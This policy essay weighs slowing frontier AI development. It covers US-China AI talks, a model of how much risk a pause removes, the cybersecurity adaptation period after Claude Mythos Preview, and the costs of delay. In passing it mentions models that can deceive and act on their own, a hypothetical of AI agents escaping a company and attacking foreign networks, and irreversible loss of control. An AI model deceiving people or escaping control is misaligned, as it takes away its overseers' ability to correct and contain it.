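The United States and China are far from agreeing to any of these terms. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks after a two-year gap.

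At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes Trump as saying he intends to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

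Each government decides what to report about its own models through an incident channel, so the channel can't serve as verification. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks. It would also give officials who might later negotiate limits some practice in dealing with each other.

China's public reaction to pacing has been hostile, at least in the form Amodei proposed. His September essay paired pacing with curbs on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The state-backed Global Times called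 the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

Both replies were aimed mainly at the attempt to restrain China. Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI, and Xi has called for the technology to stay under human control, so it remains unclear whether China would accept equal limits on both countries. Amodei's combination of measures makes this harder to find out. Export controls give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat any proposal to slow down as part of the attempt to restrain China.

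Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

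## What society would have to do with the time gained

American companies could probably slow down for several months on their own, and for longer if China slowed down too. Whether that would make anyone safer depends on how people used the time. If dangerous AI arrives a year late but software has the same flaws, the laws are the same and people understand AI models no better, the delay will only have postponed the danger by a year.

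### How much safety a month of delay buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) returns to the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff period with a 75% risk that humanity irreversibly loses control. This time the model covers a single company, which can change how it divides its compute. At full speed, the company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

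The benefit of delay depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured that. Gan infers a value from another AI Futures Project judgement, that a system of outside safety checks would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If those checks work like a 12-month pause at the start, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan's formula also gives the risk for other values. The table assumes that the company pauses at the start, continues its usual safety research during the pause, and then resumes its original development path.

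| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 6-month pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Half of Gan's value | 66% | 57% | 41% |
| Gan's value | 57% | 40% | 18% |
| Twice Gan's value | 39% | 17% | 4% |

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk holds in the lower rows of the table. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, an extra year still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Amodei expects high productivity because today's models can deceive and act on their own, making them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. This is a good reason to think safety research achieves more than it did in 2023, but a regulator cannot tell from it how much more. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that the companies cannot measure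 that improvement either.

If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns increase the risk, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model before it reaches the next. In Gan's scenario, the AI Futures Project's division of compute would then raise the risk by 5 percentage points, and its rule that only older models may do AI research would raise it by 17 points.

A government might want to promise both that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that no capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's danger would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even if a company spends all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30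 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the government could not keep both promises under any rule.

If safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, one plan lowers the risk to 8%. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of its chips, and the rest stay on safety research. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan with seven and a half months of pure safety research also leaves an 8% risk. Customers then lose about half the value of the first two years of service, but only 4% of the value over five years. Both plans assume that the company can keep buying chips while it earns almost nothing, which seems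 unlikely without public money.

The best time to slow down is disputed, and in Gan's model it depends on the assumptions about safety research. Under the basic assumptions, it is best to pause at the very start, because new knowledge then protects every later AI model. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause with ordinary safety research raises the risk, since the current AI model is already dangerous and few steps remain. But if safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger AI models, and half of early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to month nine.

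### The adaptation period

Safety research at the leading companies does little to protect people from someone else's copy of a dangerous model. The important interval for that protection is the adaptation period, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. AISI describes it as time for defenders who can already use the best closed models to prepare. Defenders have to do any work that requires such a model, such as searching their own software for the flaws it can find, within this period.

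Slowing the leader delays the start of the adaptation period but can also shorten it. In the earlier example of a follower four months behind, a leader that slows to 0.6 of full speed reaches a capability eight months late, and the follower reaches it one month after the leader instead of four. Society gets more time to prepare overall but less time to prepare with access to the model. Measures that slow copying, or that let defenders use a model before its public release, lengthen the time with access.

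### Cybersecurity after Mythos

Society has already had one adaptation period for AI hacking ability. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and ended in August with the open-weight GLM-5.3. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners early access. Even with that wait, defenders had less than five months.

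Anthropic reported flaws to open-source projects much faster than maintainers could fix them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). With less serious flaws included, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to a count reproduced by the security website Openwall (2026). Many of the reports were recent, so these shares probably rose later. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

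A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but the normal schedule allows much longer. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days or, if a patch appears within that time, until about 45 days after the patch. A flaw patched on the last of those 90 days may therefore stay secret for four and a half months. That is nearly the whole adaptation period, not counting the time the finder needs to confirm that the flaw is real.

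The workload kept growing. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by major organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a free file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. Around three-quarters of them contained something worth examining.

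Companies fixing their own code did far better. Anthropic reports that business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to open-source fixes depending on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would probably have protected more software than a few extra months of searching for flaws.

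Even a finished patch can put users at risk, because attackers can use the published change to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks. Open models can now do this too. In the $1,000 attacks on Firefox described earlier, Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, before Mozilla had shipped the fixes. Each attack took less than two days to build, while Firefox ships updates weekly. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Browser makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner.

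On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, but open models were only part of the cause because some attackers used resold access.

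None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. When the NCSC published its annual report three weeks earlier, its chief executive blamed flaws "that have been tolerated for far too long", according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Organisations could have fixed many of these weaknesses years ago without AI, so a longer adaptation period alone would probably not have made them do it. They now have less time for each fix. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

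### Tasks that take longer than a patch

Software is easier to repair than most things, because a maintainer can send the same fix to millions of machines. The table gives past examples of other work that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

| Task | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a method for examining models from a tiny model to a commercial one | Anthropic's search for interpretable features, October 2023 to May 2024 | 7 months |
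| Turn an alignment method into a product | Training on human preferences, June 2017 to January 2022 | 4½ years |
| Develop and authorise a vaccine for a new virus | Covid-19, January to December 2020 | 11 months |
| Start regular inspections under a new law | US inspectors of company auditors, July 2002 to 2004 | About 2 years |
| Pass a state law and bring it into force | California SB 53, January 2025 to January 2026 | 1 year |
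| Pass a large regulation and apply its first duties to frontier models | EU AI Act, April 2021 to August 2025 | Over 4 years |
| Introduce a new school subject | Computing in England, January 2012 to September 2014 | Under 3 years |

An adaptation period of about six months leaves comfortable time only for a patch. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capability research to cause a delay of roughly a year, which would be enough time to do some safety research and pass a state law. Amodei's two years might also be enough to set up an inspectorate, if the law already existed.

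Alignment research could gain the most from a delay, because companies can start immediately with models they already have, and AI agents can do part of the work. The two examples in the table show how much the time needed varies. Researchers can quickly apply a working method to a larger model, but nobody can predict how long it will take to find a method that makes a highly capable model safe.

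In biology, more time helps defenders only if they use it to build physical capacity and supplies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, stockpiles and equipment, which AI cannot supply as easily. It also notes that the measured help AI gave novices was not significant as of mid-2025. The Covid-19 vaccine took only 11 months because scientists had worked on the underlying technology for decades, and producing and distributing enough doses then took many more months.

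A small team of auditors can start quickly. METR's six evaluators began work at Anthropic in October, about a month after Amodei promised them access. Covering every frontier company with inspectors who can also detect cheating would take longer, because few people have the skills and AI companies want to hire them too.

Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency than the table suggests. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. But that law mostly authorised spending through officials and banks that already existed. The California law took longer than its dates suggest, because it followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed the year before.

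Jobs and schools would take longest to adapt. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that American towns exposed to competition from Chinese imports still had lower wages and employment a decade later. A pupil starting secondary school today will leave long after any slowdown now under discussion has ended. Governments can begin unemployment insurance and retraining sooner, but for the workforce to adapt before AI changes it, they would need far more delay than disclosure rules and limits on computing power can produce.

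### What has to be ready before the clock starts

If preparation starts only when the slowdown does, hiring and procurement may use up most of the time gained. Most preparation can start earlier, including work that needs money and a responsible agency. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, which matches an earlier proposal for 184 staff. They also want $80 million a year for a system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers. A year of both would cost less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter.

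The same recommendations divide responsibility among federal agencies. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as its centre of expertise. The National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA would manage cyber risks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention biological risks, and the Treasury financial risks. Without this division, agencies would lose weeks of a six-month period settling which of them is in charge.

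Each agency would also need a test of whether it had finished. For cybersecurity, a government could measure how many known serious flaws in critical software still lack a patch, and how many hours users take to install a patch once it is published. For auditors, Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. They report that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for such checks. Alignment, the task for which supporters of pacing most want the time, has no comparable test.

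Without this test, it is harder to set a rule for speeding up again. A slowdown could end on a fixed date, whether or not the work is complete, or when tests show that society is ready. Gan shows how long the second option could delay a company. If safety research is half as productive as expected, a company bound by the monthly risk ceiling falls 25 months behind schedule. If it is a quarter as productive, the company falls 52 months behind, and a rival would overtake it long before then.

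A workable rule must therefore let developers speed up as soon as they pass the tests. It must also set a date, well before the rival could catch up, and if developers have not passed by then, the government must decide openly whether to extend the slowdown. The return to full speed should be gradual, because companies that had kept buying chips could otherwise move all of them to capability research at once.

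### Measures that need no slowdown

Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out to be slow or harmless. Each measure has to target serious and irreversible harms and have minor drawbacks or clear benefits. It also must not slow the use of existing AI, penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create powers that a government or company could easily misuse.

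Several of the results clearly meet this standard. The proposed Operation Patchlight would give AI security tools and free compute to defenders of critical infrastructure, so they could fix flaws in open-source code before attackers exploited them. Another programme would use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders, and the government would stockpile respirators and run tests on equipment that cleans indoor air. These measures would help against ordinary hackers and natural pandemics even if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

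The recommendations on China are less clearly low-regret. Fist and colleagues want tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation. They think these measures together could extend the American lead from about eight months to over two years. A longer lead would give defenders more time but, as with Amodei's plan, the measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach.

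The proposed programmes would also take longer than any likely adaptation period. Patchlight would take three years, and the Rust programme is intended to finish before 2030. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, which would have given the United States about four months to prepare. GLM-5.3, which has at least part of that ability, was available by the end of August. Governments should therefore plan for the shorter estimates of the lag and begin the long programmes before anyone announces the capability they are meant to defend against.

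### What delay costs

The greatest harm from slowing AI may be medical. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths (a figure chosen for illustration), a one-year delay in reaching that point would mean about six million more deaths.

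Six million is about 0.075% of the world's population. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. With Gan's value for the productivity of safety research, a year's pause lowers the risk by far more than this, even if the risk at full speed is only 5%, the lower end of the median estimates that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The pause would cut that 5% to about 2%. But the catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control, which some people might survive, and if safety research achieves nothing, the six million lives would be lost without reducing the risk. The disagreement is therefore less about how large the risk is than about whether anyone can use the time to reduce it.

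A slowdown could also do less medical harm than this calculation suggests. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, and a better model shortens those trials only a little. Medical researchers could keep using existing models throughout a slowdown, and they would have more compute to run them if a rule moved compute from capability research to customers.

Delay can also concentrate power, because a few companies and governments have a capability that everyone else lacks while defenders prepare. Anthropic chose all of the roughly 50 organisations that worked with Mythos Preview in its first month. If the adaptation period for a more general ability were two years instead of five months, those who had the ability might gain a lasting advantage over competitors, other countries or their own citizens. Using outside evaluators and giving many defenders access would reduce this danger, though the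 agency that decides who gets access would itself become powerful.

### Public support

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI progress. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a poll the following month in which 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. In the same poll, 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

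Both polls predate the events of 2026, and neither asked people what they would give up. Someone who wants safety rules may still object to a worse chatbot, a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead in AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% already wanted to slow AI down, yet development continued to accelerate. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against disruption could instead produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres. A government that wants public support to last through a slowdown would do well to publish what it is using the time for and how much of that work it has finished.
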